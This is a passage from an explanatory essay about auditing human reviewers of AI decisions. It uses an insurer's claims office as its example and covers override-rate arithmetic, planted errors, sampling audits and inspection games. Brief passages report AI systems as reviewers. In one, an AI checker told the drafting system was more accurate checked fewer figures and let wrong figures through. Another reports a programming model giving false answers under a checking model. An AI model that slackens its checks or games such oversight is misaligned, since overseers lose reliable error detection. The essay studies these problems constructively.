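Justiciability means that people can challenge a decision in court or on appeal, and accountability means that overseers may be liable when they fail through negligence or intent. Together, these address all four areas. A successful appeal also gives the officer some feedback, which is otherwise rare. But appeals reveal only some of the errors. A customer who receives €3,000 too much will not appeal, and many customers whose claims the insurer wrongly refuses do not appeal either, as Cigna expected of its patients.

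Finally, transparency applies to the oversight as well as to the AI. The insurer would disclose whether a person really examined a claim, whether that person used another AI system, and how well its reviewers performed in tests. Laux expects benefits in all four areas and insists that the public must be able to understand what the insurer publishes. Claimants need this information to hold anyone to account. The Uber drivers had to sue to find out how little the company could show about its reviewers.

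Laux expects every principle to improve incentives wherever it applies, but expects the effects on competence to range from positive to harmful. The approach is therefore better suited to officers who skip files than to those who read them and still miss the error. Most of the physicians in the heart-sound study did not notice that the AI was failing, even though they had no quota to meet and nothing to gain from agreeing with it.

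### Two older designs

Safety engineers and accountants have long designed for human error, without using the term "institutionalised distrust". The psychologist James Reason argued that organisations should expect even good people to make mistakes and should place several defences between a mistake and an accident. He compared these defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes come from what a person does in the moment, such as clicking "approve" too soon. Others, which he called latent conditions, come from earlier decisions by managers and designers.

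Suppose officers miss 20% of errors, and a second check before payment also misses 20%. If the two miss errors independently, only 4% get past both (0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose both work perfectly on four days out of five, but on the fifth a rush of claims leaves them no time and both miss everything. Each still misses 20% on average, but 20% of errors now get through, five times as many. The daily target is a latent condition that makes both checks fail at once, and a third check done in the same hurry would miss the same errors.

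Many banks and insurers also separate operations, risk control and internal audit, an arrangement known as the "three lines". In the claims office, the officers and their managers decide claims and are responsible for the risks. A risk-control unit, which has no claims to process, sets limits and monitors for problems. Internal auditors check both groups and report to the board, so the head of claims cannot suppress their findings.

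Reason was mainly concerned with unintended errors, while the three lines model mainly deals with conflicts of interest. Laux's principles cover both problems and give outsiders, such as claimants and courts, a larger role. The three lines model is more specific about who reports to whom, which Laux's principle of limited competence leaves open.

With any of these designs, several controls may be no safer than one. Shapiro observed that overlapping controls sometimes catch what one of them missed, but that sometimes a single failure sets off others. For example, if the insurer's auditors select files by reading the officers' notes, an officer who writes "no concerns" on everything will escape the audit as well.

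### Costs of distrust

Rotating auditors reduces their expertise. If an auditor needs a year to learn how the AI fails and leaves after three, the insurer has a beginner for a third of the time. Laux concedes this and proposes combining some rotation with a minimum level of skill. The insurer could also stagger the terms, replacing one of three auditors each year so that two experienced ones always remain. Staggering weakens the protection that rotation gives, though, because the auditors who stay can introduce newcomers to their friends in the claims department as well as share their knowledge.

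A more serious worry is that checking people makes them work less willingly. The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). In their experiment, one participant, the agent, had 120 points and could give any number of them to another, the principal, who received double. Beforehand, the principal could leave the agent free to choose or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version. A purely selfish agent would give nothing when free and exactly the minimum when forced, so a principal facing such agents would always gain by imposing one. But many agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum. When the minimum was 5 or 10 points, principals who imposed it received less on average than those who left the agent free. Many agents took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

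Kasneci and Kasneci recommend a similar control, a minimum review time. An officer who used to spend ten minutes on a difficult claim might respond to a one-minute minimum by spending only one minute.

When Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner repeated the experiment in *Hidden costs of control* (2012), they again found that some people reacted badly to control, but usually not strongly enough to make it a mistake. The game also measures how generously people give points, which is quite different from how carefully they check invoices. The principal in the game chose to distrust one particular person, whereas Braithwaite's approach applies the same rule to everyone. Officers may resent a random audit of all staff less than a manager who singles them out, but an insurer would have to ask them to find out. The objection is strongest where officers already work carefully, because officers who approve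 everything unread have little willing effort to lose.

### Who audits the auditors?

Shapiro pointed out that people who guard against abuses of trust must themselves be trusted. An auditor can lie, take bribes or ignore misconduct, and often knows more about the work than anyone who might check it. Hiring a second auditor to check the first raises the same problem again.

Bendor and Swistak (2024) proved in *On Accountability and Hierarchy* that however many levels an organisation adds, either someone at the top goes unreviewed or the reviews run in a circle at some point. If everyone has a reviewer, the chain from any officer to that officer's reviewer, then to the reviewer's reviewer, and so on, never ends. Because an organisation has a limited number of people, someone must eventually appear in the chain twice, which makes a circle.

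A circle is quite practical. The insurer's auditors could re-examine a sample of appeal decisions, while the appeals team re-examines a sample of the auditors' findings. In a political system, elections close the circle, because officials govern citizens, who in turn judge the people at the top. Bendor and Swistak show that this has a drawback. Specialised knowledge is scarce, so some experts will have to answer to people who know less about the subject, just as an insurer's board may have to judge auditors whose statistics it cannot follow.

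The proof covers who reviews whom but not how well they review, so two teams that sign off each other's work without reading it would still meet its conditions.

Extra levels of auditing add little work. If one auditor re-examines 5% of the 150 files an officer reviews each day, and a second auditor re-examines 5% of those, the first audits an average of 7.5 files a day and the second fewer than one. If each file takes as long to audit as to review, all the auditing together takes less than 5.3% of the time of the original review, however many levels the insurer adds at this rate. But the second auditor sees only about one of this officer's files every three days, and could take months to discover that the first auditor is careless.

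### From public bodies to companies

Laux wrote the principles mainly for public institutions and says only that they may be relevant to companies. An insurer's customers do not elect its managers, but unhappy customers can often go elsewhere, which citizens seldom can. Competition can discourage bad review only if customers can recognise it, though, and a refusal letter looks the same whether or not anyone read the file.

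Braithwaite (1997) argued that the separation of powers should extend to private business because concentrated private power also threatens liberty. A company can create its own appeals body, as Meta did with its Oversight Board, but it can usually also weaken or abolish such checks unless a law or contract prevents it. Principles that address auditors' incentives are therefore the hardest for a company to adopt credibly without outside help.

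It also remains unclear how much the six principles would achieve together. Laux predicts their effects but does not measure them, and calls for more research on how incentives affect overseers. The principles can also conflict, as rotation and expertise do, so evidence for each one separately would not show how well they work together. An insurer could introduce all six in some of its offices, chosen at random, and compare how many known errors get through there and in its other offices. The principle of justification seems to require such a test, since the scheme is itself a form of oversight that people would be asked to trust.

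## How to measure whether a reviewer is reviewing

Auditors call any step meant to prevent or catch a mistake a control, and they distinguish between controls that are well designed, in place and operating effectively. A control is well designed if it would catch mistakes when people carry it out as written. It is in place once the organisation has given people the job and the tools. It operates effectively if people carry it out month after month and it catches what it should. A commentary published by Mondaq, a legal-news site, applies this distinction to human review of AI and warns against skipping steps. Managers may treat a review as in place because someone has the job, and as proved to work because someone ticked a box.

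The insurer can check part of the design with arithmetic. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the condition *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of outputs to review, *L* the time a proper review takes and *C* the reviewer time available. The claims officer has three minutes for each file, so if a proper review takes five, the officer has time for only 60% of the work and the design fails. To check that the control is in place, a manager can log in as an officer and try to reject a claim. Checking that the control operates is harder, because the evidence has to come from the officers' daily work.

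### Logs and review times

A log of who approved each claim and when can expose reviews that cannot have happened, such as an approval entered while the officer was on holiday. But the Mondaq commentary points out that an approval record may not show what information the reviewer had, whether they evaluated it independently, or why they accepted the recommendation. A record of which documents the officer opened is more useful, though it doesn't show whether the officer read them.

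Review times are most informative when they are very short. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) borrows a formula from search theory. If a file contains an error that takes κ minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − exp(−*V*/κ). If κ is two minutes, an officer who spends 20 seconds on each file catches about 15% of the errors, and one who spends three minutes catches about 78%.

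Long review times prove much less. The formula assumes that the officer keeps looking, but a three-minute review may consist of 20 seconds of reading and a phone call. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, also cite an experiment in which making people wait before answering did not stop them from missing rare targets. The insurer can learn a little more by comparing review times with file lengths. An officer who spends three minutes on both a one-page claim and a forty-page claim is probably not reading the longer one.

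There is some evidence from real work that the time allowed affects the quality of review. Research cited in *Flow-by-Flow* found that patent examiners search less and grant more patents after a promotion that cuts the hours they have for each application, and that those patents are less likely to be valid.

Review times can fall without reviewers being neglectful. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who weighs the effort of checking against the harm from missed errors will check less as the AI improves. The danger is that reviewers overestimate the AI. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, not on people, by asking it to check nine figures in each of a series of business briefs. When told that the drafting system made a tenth as many errors as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief than when told the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead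 of none. A manager who sees review times fall should find out whether the AI has improved.

### What the override rate should be

The insurer can calculate how often a competent officer ought to override the AI. Let *e* be the share of the AI's recommendations that are wrong, and *s* the officer's catch rate, meaning the share of those errors that the officer detects and rejects. Correct overrides then make up *e* × *s* of all files. The other 1 − *e* of the recommendations are sound, but the officer rejects some of them by mistake. If *f* is the rate at which that happens, mistaken overrides make up (1 − *e*) × *f* of all files. The expected override rate is the sum:

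*e*·*s* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

Suppose the AI is wrong on 5% of claims, and the officer catches 60% of its errors but mistakenly rejects 1% of its sound recommendations. The expected override rate is 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0395, or about 4%. In 500 files, this officer would override the AI about 20 times and be right about 15 times.

Suppose an officer reviews 500 files and overrides none. If the true override rate were 3.95%, the chance of this would be (1 − 0.0395)⁵⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. The insurer can reach a similar conclusion without guessing *s* and *f*. Under a standard statistical rule that Lijo applies to error rates, if something has not happened in *k* cases, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/*k*. For 500 files, that limit is 0.6%. Even if the officer never rejects a sound recommendation, *e* × *s* must then be below 0.6%, so if *e* is 5%, the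 catch rate *s* must be below 12%. A catch rate that low is strong evidence of neglect if the officer has a working reject button and knows the job.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a framework for overseeing AI in software security, says more bluntly that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors "is not reviewing". That is too strong unless the operator has reviewed a minimum number of cases. If the AI is wrong on only 0.5% of claims, an officer who catches 60% of the errors and makes no mistaken overrides has a 22% chance of going 500 files without an override. This calculation treats files as independent. If the AI's errors come in bursts, for example when a garage changes the layout of its invoices, a careful officer may have long stretches with nothing to reject.

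All of this depends on knowing *e*, which can't be estimated from the officer's overrides because they leave out the errors the officer missed. Someone else has to re-examine a random sample of files, including those the officer approved.

A normal override rate is much weaker evidence than a rate of zero. An officer who rejects every twenty-fifth file unread also has an override rate of 4%. Of 500 files, 25 contain an error. This officer will reject 20 files, of which about one will contain an error and the other 19 will be sound recommendations. The formula has two unknowns, *s* and *f*, so many combinations of them can produce the same override rate.

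The insurer can tell the two officers apart by re-examining their overrides. About 15 of the careful officer's 20 overrides will be correct, compared with one of the other officer's 20. Dividing these numbers by the 25 errors expected in the files gives catch rates of 60% and 4%. An auditor has to reopen only 20 files for each officer.

A steady override rate can also hide a fall in the officer's catch rate. Suppose the AI gets worse and is now wrong on 10% of claims, but the officer still overrides 3.95% of all claims. If *f* is still 1%, mistaken overrides account for 0.9 percentage points and correct overrides for the remaining 3.05. The officer's catch rate has fallen from 60% to about 31%, although the monthly report shows the same override rate.

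### Reasons and first answers

A written reason is good evidence of review when it contains something the officer could have learned only from the file, such as "the repair invoice is dated two days before the accident". A phrase like "documents reviewed, no concerns" would fit any claim. If only rejections need a reason, officers may avoid rejecting claims, so the insurer could also ask for reasons on a random selection of approvals. It should compare the written reasons with the AI's summary, because an officer in a hurry can copy a specific-sounding reason from there. Even an original reason shows only that somebody looked at the file, and the decision may still be wrong.

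Ghanem recommends that reviewers record a judgement before they see the AI's recommendation, and that the organisation track how often they do this and how often they disagree with the AI. The insurer can then measure how accurate officers are without help and how often they abandon a correct answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI. In the heart-sound study, answering first did not help participants, but it let the researchers see that participants' unaided judgement had not declined. Recording a judgement first may therefore be useful for measuring review even where it does not improve it.

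An officer can defeat this check by entering a quick guess. If 90% of claims deserve payment, an officer who always enters "pay" without opening the file will be right 90% of the time. The insurer should therefore look at first answers on claims that deserve refusal, where an officer who always enters "pay" would always be wrong.

### How to plant an error

A planted error is an error that the organisation deliberately puts into the review queue to test whether the reviewer catches it. Because the organisation knows which files are wrong, it can measure the catch rate directly. Anthropic ran a test of this kind, in which testers of Claude Code received a dangerous command in place of a routine request.

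For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a hospital over nine months. The radiologists had agreed to take part. An insurer could follow the same steps.

1. Make the errors realistic. The researchers used real mammograms and chose cancers of different types and levels of difficulty. The insurer could take mistakes that its AI has really made and copy them into invented claims.
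2. Hide them. The researchers gave each case a fictitious name, date of birth and identification number, along with a suitable medical history. They added cases so slowly that the share of mammograms showing cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. No radiologist reported recognising a planted case.
3. Remove them before they do harm. The researchers blocked the planted cases from official interpretation, and told a radiologist that a case was planted only if he or she tried to file a final abnormal report. The insurer would have to stop its payment system from acting on a planted claim. If that safeguard failed, an invented claimant would be safer than a real customer whose file the insurer had altered.
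4. Score both kinds of mistake. The 50 mammograms without cancer showed how often radiologists raised a false alarm. An officer who rejects every claim will catch every planted error, so the insurer needs planted claims without errors too.

Testers can easily plant the wrong kinds of error. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems to review. Together the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. People may miss different things, but a test that only alters figures would not show whether officers notice a missing page. Litvak also says it is unknown how the planted errors compare with those in real papers, and an insurer will have the same doubt about its own test unless it copies real mistakes.

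Suppose an officer catches 12 of 20 planted errors. The best estimate of the catch rate is 60%, but luck can affect the result in such a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. If the true catch rate were 36%, the officer would have only a 2.5% chance of catching 12 or more, and if it were 81%, a 2.5% chance of catching 12 or fewer. The insurer therefore cannot conclude that this officer is worse than a colleague who caught 15.

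At one planted error a day, collecting 20 results for one officer takes four working weeks. Pooling ten officers gives 200 in the same time, and 120 catches out of 200 would narrow the interval to about 53% to 67%. That is precise enough to judge the office as a whole, but the pooled figure won't identify the weak officers. Neglect can be detected much sooner than small differences in skill, because an officer with a catch rate of 60% will miss five planted errors in a row only about 1% of the time.

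The insurer can also test officers outside the queue, by giving them flawed files in a quiet room and telling them it is a test. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) did something similar with 20 professionals in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*. After a data-analysis task with an AI agent, participants had to improve a plan and evaluate a finished analysis without AI, so that the agent's help would not hide how well they could find flaws themselves. Such a test measures skill, while planted errors in the queue measure what officers do on an ordinary day. An officer who catches 85% of the errors in the test but 40% in the queue can find errors and probably lacks time or motivation, while one who catches 40% in both needs training.

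### Rare errors

The hospital study also gives a reason to distrust the results of such tests. Nine months after the last planted case, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, half of which showed cancer. Evans and colleagues found that radiologists missed 12% of the cancers in the laboratory, compared with 30% of the same cancers in their daily work. In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in daily work, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

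The researchers attribute the difference mainly to how rare cancer was in daily work. The comparison is imperfect, because the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study and had no other work to do. But laboratory experiments that change only how often a target appears have found the same pattern. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that people miss rare targets mostly because their attention drifts. Whatever the cause, an insurer that tests its officers on files full of errors will overestimate the share of errors they catch on an ordinary day.

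Planted errors make errors less rare, so they might improve detection as well as measure it. Becker and colleagues tested this with students who searched for a letter T among similar shapes. In some blocks, the researchers scattered 50 extra trials among 250 ordinary ones. Each extra trial contained a T, which the computer pointed out after the student answered. In these blocks, students found more of the rare targets in the ordinary trials, without raising more false alarms. In a later version with a harder display, students found 75.6% of targets with the extra trials and 68.0% without them.

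The benefit did not spread to other kinds of target. When students had to look for both T and O, and all the planted targets were the same letter, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that the planted targets had drawn the students' gaze towards similar shapes without making their search more thorough. If claims officers behave the same way, planting altered invoices will help them find altered invoices, but they may keep missing expired policies.

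Other experiments found that adding targets also increased false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only one, inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback, helped people find rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared two ways of using the same amount of reading time. In one, two people searched each image independently and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image but also saw many planted targets. The planted targets made people readier to report a target, which raised both hits and false alarms, but the study found no convincing evidence that they got better at telling targets from non-targets. Chen and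 Howe advised against a clinical trial. They compared planted targets with double reading, so their results do not show that planted targets are useless to someone who works alone.

They also planted far more targets than most organisations could, raising the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. An officer who reviews 150 files a day, 5% of which contain an error, would need more than 100 planted files a day to reach 44%. One planted file a day would raise the share of errors only from 5% to about 5.6%, so it would measure ordinary work fairly but probably do little to keep the officer alert.

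### Fictional threats at airports

Airports have planted errors on a large scale for years. In threat image projection, software inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was fictional, and the system records the share of projected threats each screener detects, called the hit rate. Many countries require the system. At many airports under EU rules, a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

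At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners detected 88% of projected threats. But this may overstate how well they would find real ones, because some of the projected images looked unrealistic. The researchers asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images. After correcting for the sample's disproportionate share of missed images, they found that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario. Sometimes the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, or a gun lay on top of a small purse where no attacker would put it. The problem affected 65% of images with a threat projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase. The researchers still think the system serves its purpose, since screeners perceived two-thirds of the images as realistic.

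A control can be in place without operating, as happened at US airports. *Aviation Security* (Grover, 2016), Senate testimony from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) required airports to send it their threat image projection results every month. In the 2013 fiscal year, nearly 14% of airports sent none. Some airports had bought new X-ray machines that were incompatible with the software, so the projection system stayed off for an extended period. Staff at airports with older machines had to upload the results by hand, and some did not. The TSA had no process for checking that every airport had reported.

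The TSA also sends people through checkpoints with real prohibited items or simulated bombs. In 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat these covert tests at 40 airports where local TSA staff had been running them. At most airports, screeners did worse when the contractor ran the test. The TSA was still investigating why, but said the first results seemed to confirm its suspicion that the local tests were not staying secret. It told its airport managers about the findings and set up testing teams at headquarters. Grover reported that partial results from another six months of contractor testing showed a smaller gap.

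### How reviewers game the measures

Once officers know what the insurer measures, they can improve their numbers without improving their work. An officer who must spend a minimum time on each file can open it, wait and approve it. The insurer could also record scrolling and opened documents, but an officer can scroll through a policy without reading it. Review times are more useful for finding impossible workloads than for setting targets.

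An officer who worries about having too few overrides can reject a few claims at random. Each of these rejections delays a customer whose claim was sound, but re-examining overrides will expose them, as the earlier calculation showed. A cleverer officer will make overrides that are correct but trivial, such as changing a payment by €2 to fix a rounding error. The insurer can respond by weighting each override by the amount of money involved, but someone must then decide how much weight to give errors that don't involve money.

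Officers can also learn to recognise planted files, for example because the claim numbers come from an unusual range or the invented claimants have no earlier correspondence. A screener who hunts for flaws in the projected image can score well and still miss a real gun. Ghanem advises treating the set of planted errors as sensitive and changing it regularly. The insurer would therefore retire a planted claim once officers have seen it, since they will talk to one another. But new planted errors may be easier or harder than the old ones, so an officer's score may change from one month to the next even if the officer reviews just as carefully. Trying new errors on a separate group first helps, if the insurer has enough staff.

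Managers also have a motive to cheat if their bonuses depend on the results. They can warn the office that a test is coming. The TSA's experience suggests that someone from outside the office should run at least some of the tests. However, outsiders know less about the work and may plant errors that no real claim would contain.

One way to detect recognisable planted errors is to compare a reviewer's miss rates on planted and real errors. Ghanem proposes dividing the miss rate on the AI's own errors by the miss rate on errors planted independently of the AI. If an officer misses 20% of planted errors, but re-examination of a random sample of files shows that the officer misses 50% of the AI's real ones, the ratio is 2.5. Ghanem interprets a ratio above 1 as a sign that the reviewer and the AI tend to fail on the same cases, for example because the reviewer has adopted the AI's assumptions.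 The ratio would also be high if the planted errors were too easy or the officer had learned to recognise them. To test for recognition, the insurer could ask officers to mark any file they suspect is planted. If they can't pick out the planted files, recognition is an unlikely explanation.

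## Sampling audits: which decisions to re-examine and how audits change behaviour

Officers' records leave out the errors they missed, so the insurer needs someone to reopen files that officers have already passed. Reopening every file would take as much work as the first review, so auditors reopen a sample. This sampling audit lets the insurer estimate how many bad decisions get through. It also gives officers a reason to read the next file, because an auditor may check it later. A selection that works well for one of these purposes may work badly for the other.

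### Ways of choosing files

In simple random sampling, every file is equally likely to be chosen. The insurer's software might draw 300 of last month's 10,000 files. Nobody's judgement affects which files are chosen, so the error rate in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the rate in all the files.

Stratified sampling divides the files into groups, called strata, and draws files at random from each. The insurer can then sample some groups more heavily than others, for example one in five claims above €10,000 and one in fifty below.

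Risk-based sampling selects the files where a mistake is more likely or would do more harm, such as large payments, refusals, or claims that an officer approved in ten seconds.

"Strategic sampling" has no settled meaning and can cover any purposeful choice of files, including a risk-based one. Here it is more useful to limit the term to sampling that takes account of how officers adapt to audits. If auditors only ever reopen claims above €10,000, officers will notice within weeks and stop reading the smaller ones. An insurer that samples strategically therefore favours risky files but includes enough randomness that officers cannot safely skip any file. It selects files for audit only after officers have closed them.

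### How many files to audit

Suppose a share *p* of all decisions is wrong, and an auditor reopens *n* of them at random. Each file has a chance of 1 − *p* of being sound, so the chance that all *n* are sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one bad decision is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With an error rate of 5%, a sample of 20 files has a 64% chance of containing an error. To raise that chance to 95%, the insurer needs to sample ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) files, rounded up, where *p* is the error rate. That gives 59 files at an error rate of 5%, 299 at 1%, and nearly 3,000 at 0.1%.

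An insurer that audits 59 random files and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. But finding an error does not show that the rate is above 5%. An office with an error rate of only 1% has a 45% chance of at least one error in 59 files, so a manager who orders an investigation whenever an audit finds an error will investigate many good offices.

Lijo uses the same arithmetic to work out when an organisation may stop checking an AI's work. As before, κ is the average time needed to find an error; *R* is the time needed to repair one, and *C* is the time a missed error wastes later. Checking saves time only while the AI's error rate is above κ / (*C* − *R*). If κ is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 and *C* is 600, the threshold is about 0.85%. To show with 95% confidence that the AI is below it, the organisation needs to audit 352 drafts of the same kind of work and find no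 errors. A new version of the AI may make different mistakes, so the count arguably has to start again after each update.

These numbers assume the auditor recognises every error. If the auditor recognises only 80% of them, *p* becomes 0.8 × *p* in the formula, and the required samples grow from 59 to 74 and from 299 to 373. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example in which an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 data-protection controls each year and has an 80% chance of noticing a fault in any control inspected. The chance of catching a particular faulty control is 8/20 × 0.8, or 32%, in one audit, and 1 − 0.68³, or 68.6%, over three.

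The three-year figure is calculated as if every audit were a fresh chance to notice the fault. But an auditor who has never learned to recognise one kind of fault will miss it every year. If a fifth of all faults are of that kind, the chance of noticing a fault over three audits is 62.7%, and further audits by the same person cannot raise it above 80%.

Auditors also raise false alarms, which matter especially when real errors are rare. Suppose 1% of decisions are wrong, and the auditor catches 80% of those but also marks 2% of sound decisions as wrong. The audit will report an error rate of about 2.8%, most of it false alarms. If *m* is the reported rate, *a* the auditor's catch rate and *b* the false-alarm rate, the true rate is (*m* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*), which here is 0.0078 / 0.78, or 1%. The insurer can learn *a* and *b* only by giving auditors some files whose right answers it already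 knows, much as it plants errors for officers.

### Weighting the results

Suppose officers made 10,000 decisions last month, of which 500 were high-risk. Auditors reopened 200 of the high-risk files and 100 of the others.

| | Decisions | Audited | Errors found | Error rate in sample | Estimated errors in all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 500 | 200 | 20 | 10% | 50 |
| Other | 9,500 | 100 | 1 | 1% | 95 |
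| Total | 10,000 | 300 | 21 | 7% | 145 |

The auditors found 21 errors in 300 files, a raw rate of 7%, but two-thirds of the sample came from the high-risk 5% of files. Each audited high-risk file represents 2.5 files (500/200), while each of the others represents 95 (9,500/100). With these weights, the estimated total is about 145 errors in 10,000 decisions, or 1.45%. A manager who told the board "7%" would overstate the error rate almost fivefold. To calculate the weights, the insurer has to record each file's chance of selection when it draws the sample.

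The weighted estimate is uncertain because 95 of its 145 errors are extrapolated from a single error found in 100 files. That result is compatible with a true rate of about 0.03% to 5.4%. Even if the estimate for high-risk files were exact, the overall rate could be between 0.5% and 5.7%.

If the insurer cared only about estimating the overall error rate, it should have audited about 41 high-risk files and 259 others, the split given by the standard formula for dividing a sample among groups. That would have cut the standard error, a measure of how far an estimate typically falls from the truth, from about 0.95 to 0.63 percentage points. A simple random sample of 300 would also have been more precise than the insurer's split, with a standard error of about 0.7 points, but it would have found only four or five errors to correct instead of 21.

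No weighting can recover the overall error rate from a purely risk-based sample. If all 300 audits go to high-risk files, the other 9,500 files could contain no errors or 500, and the audit results would be the same. The insurer also couldn't find out whether it has defined "high-risk" correctly. If it bases its risk scores on past audit findings, auditors will keep returning to where they have already looked, and a kind of error that nobody has looked for will never appear in the data.

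*Random Sample as a Pre-pilot Evaluation for AI in Public Sector* makes a similar point about testing AI systems in government. Data from everyday operations reflect existing policies and habits, whereas a random sample can serve as a benchmark and expose wrong assumptions. The insurer should therefore keep drawing some files at random from every group, including the ones everyone believes are safe.

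### The inspection game

Audits also change what officers do. Let *q* be the chance that an auditor reopens a given file, *d* the chance that the audit exposes an officer who skipped it, *F* the penalty, and *c* the cost to the officer of reading the file. An officer who skips the file saves *c* but faces an expected penalty of *q* × *d* × *F*. Reading is therefore the better choice if:

*q* · *d* · *F* ≥ *c*

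Suppose a complicated claim takes six minutes to read, and an officer who earns €40 an hour values that time at €4. If the officer skips the reading, an audit of that claim has a 50% chance of exposing it, and the officer would pay €200 to avoid the reprimand. To deter skipping, the probability *q* that a claim is audited must then be at least 4 / (0.5 × 200), or 4%.

The result depends heavily on *d*, the chance that an audit exposes an officer who did not read the file. This chance is very low if the auditor checks only whether the decision was right. If 2% of the AI's recommendations are wrong, an officer who approves everything unread is still right 98% of the time. An auditor who recognises 80% of errors will expose that officer in only 1.6% of audited files. With a €200 penalty, even auditing every file would create an expected penalty of only €3.20 per file, less than the €4 it costs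 to read one. To deter officers from skipping the reading, auditors also have to look for signs that the officer read the file, such as the documents opened and the reasons given.

Better AI can make people more likely to skip reviews. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) models academic peer reviewers who can decline an invitation, accept and do the work, or accept and shirk. Shirking becomes more attractive as generative AI improves. Past a certain point, less conscientious reviewers who would once have declined start to accept and shirk. The journal then gets more reviewers but less effort from the average one. A claims officer could likewise have an AI write a specific-sounding reason for each approval. If that halved *d* to 0.25, the insurer would have to audit 8% of files instead of 4%.

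So far the audit rate has been fixed, but auditors respond to incentives too. Suppose each audit costs the audit team €10, and the team values exposing a skipped file at €200. If officers skip a share *s* of files, an audit is worth *s* × 0.5 × €200 to the team, which covers its cost only if *s* is at least 10%.

Game theorists call this an inspection game. If auditors reopen more than 4% of files, every officer reads every file, so the audits expose nobody and the auditors cut back to save money. Once the rate drops below 4%, officers start skipping files and auditing becomes worthwhile again. The only equilibrium, where neither side has a reason to change, is for auditors to reopen 4% of files and officers to skip 10%. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) analyses a game of this kind in which inspections catch offenders only some of the time. That game's only equilibrium always includes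 some inspection and some offending.

If the insurer doubles the penalty to €400, officers are indifferent at an audit rate of 2%, so the auditors audit half as often. The skipping rate stays at 10%, because it depends only on what auditing costs and what the auditors gain from it. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, suggests that this might explain why many field studies did not find less crime where punishments were higher. By the same reasoning, the insurer could reduce skipping by rewarding auditors more for each skipped file they expose. If exposing a skipped file were worth €400 to them, officers would skip 5% of files. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this the "strategic incentive effect", in which changing one side's incentives changes only the other side's behaviour.

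Real people follow the theory only in part. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, had 196 people play an inspection game for money in a laboratory. Half could steal from one another, and the other half could pay to inspect them. Each person played 15 rounds with a low penalty and 15 with a high one. The higher penalty reduced both theft and inspection, and theft fell more. In theory, inspections should have fallen from 83% to 20% and theft should have stayed at 50%. A larger penalty may therefore deter officers, but the insurer will probably lose some of the benefit as its auditors check less often.

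The same problem arises when AI systems play both roles. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, trained one language model to solve programming problems and another to check its answers. In their analysis, a stronger penalty for bad answers reduces the checker's incentive to audit, and fixed rewards do not lead to a stable result. They therefore had a third program adjust the rewards as the two models adapted, which cut false answers on programming tests by as much as 52%. An insurer could similarly revise its audit rate and penalties every few months based on audit findings.

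### Committing to an announced rate

The auditors in the inspection game relax because they choose the audit rate anew each time. The outcome changes if the insurer announces a rate and cannot change it later. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) calls this "inspector leadership", following a 1966 paper by Maschler. The inspector commits to a random schedule. The other side's best response is then to obey the rules as long as inspections remain, and the inspector ends up better off.

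Officers in the claims office are indifferent between reading and skipping a file when the audit rate is 4%, so the insurer might announce a rate of 5%, at which every officer does better by reading. On 10,000 files, the insurer then pays for 500 audits and, in theory, no files are skipped. Without commitment, it would have paid for 400 audits and 1,000 files would have been skipped. Once the insurer commits to a rate, a larger penalty is also useful. With a penalty of €400, an announced rate of 2.5% deters skipping as well as 5% did with the original penalty.

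The insurer will find it hard to keep its promise to audit. If 500 audits a month expose almost nobody in a year, the finance department will question the expense. The insurer can make it harder to back out by signing a multi-year contract with an outside firm, having software draw the files automatically, and publishing the number of audits completed each month.

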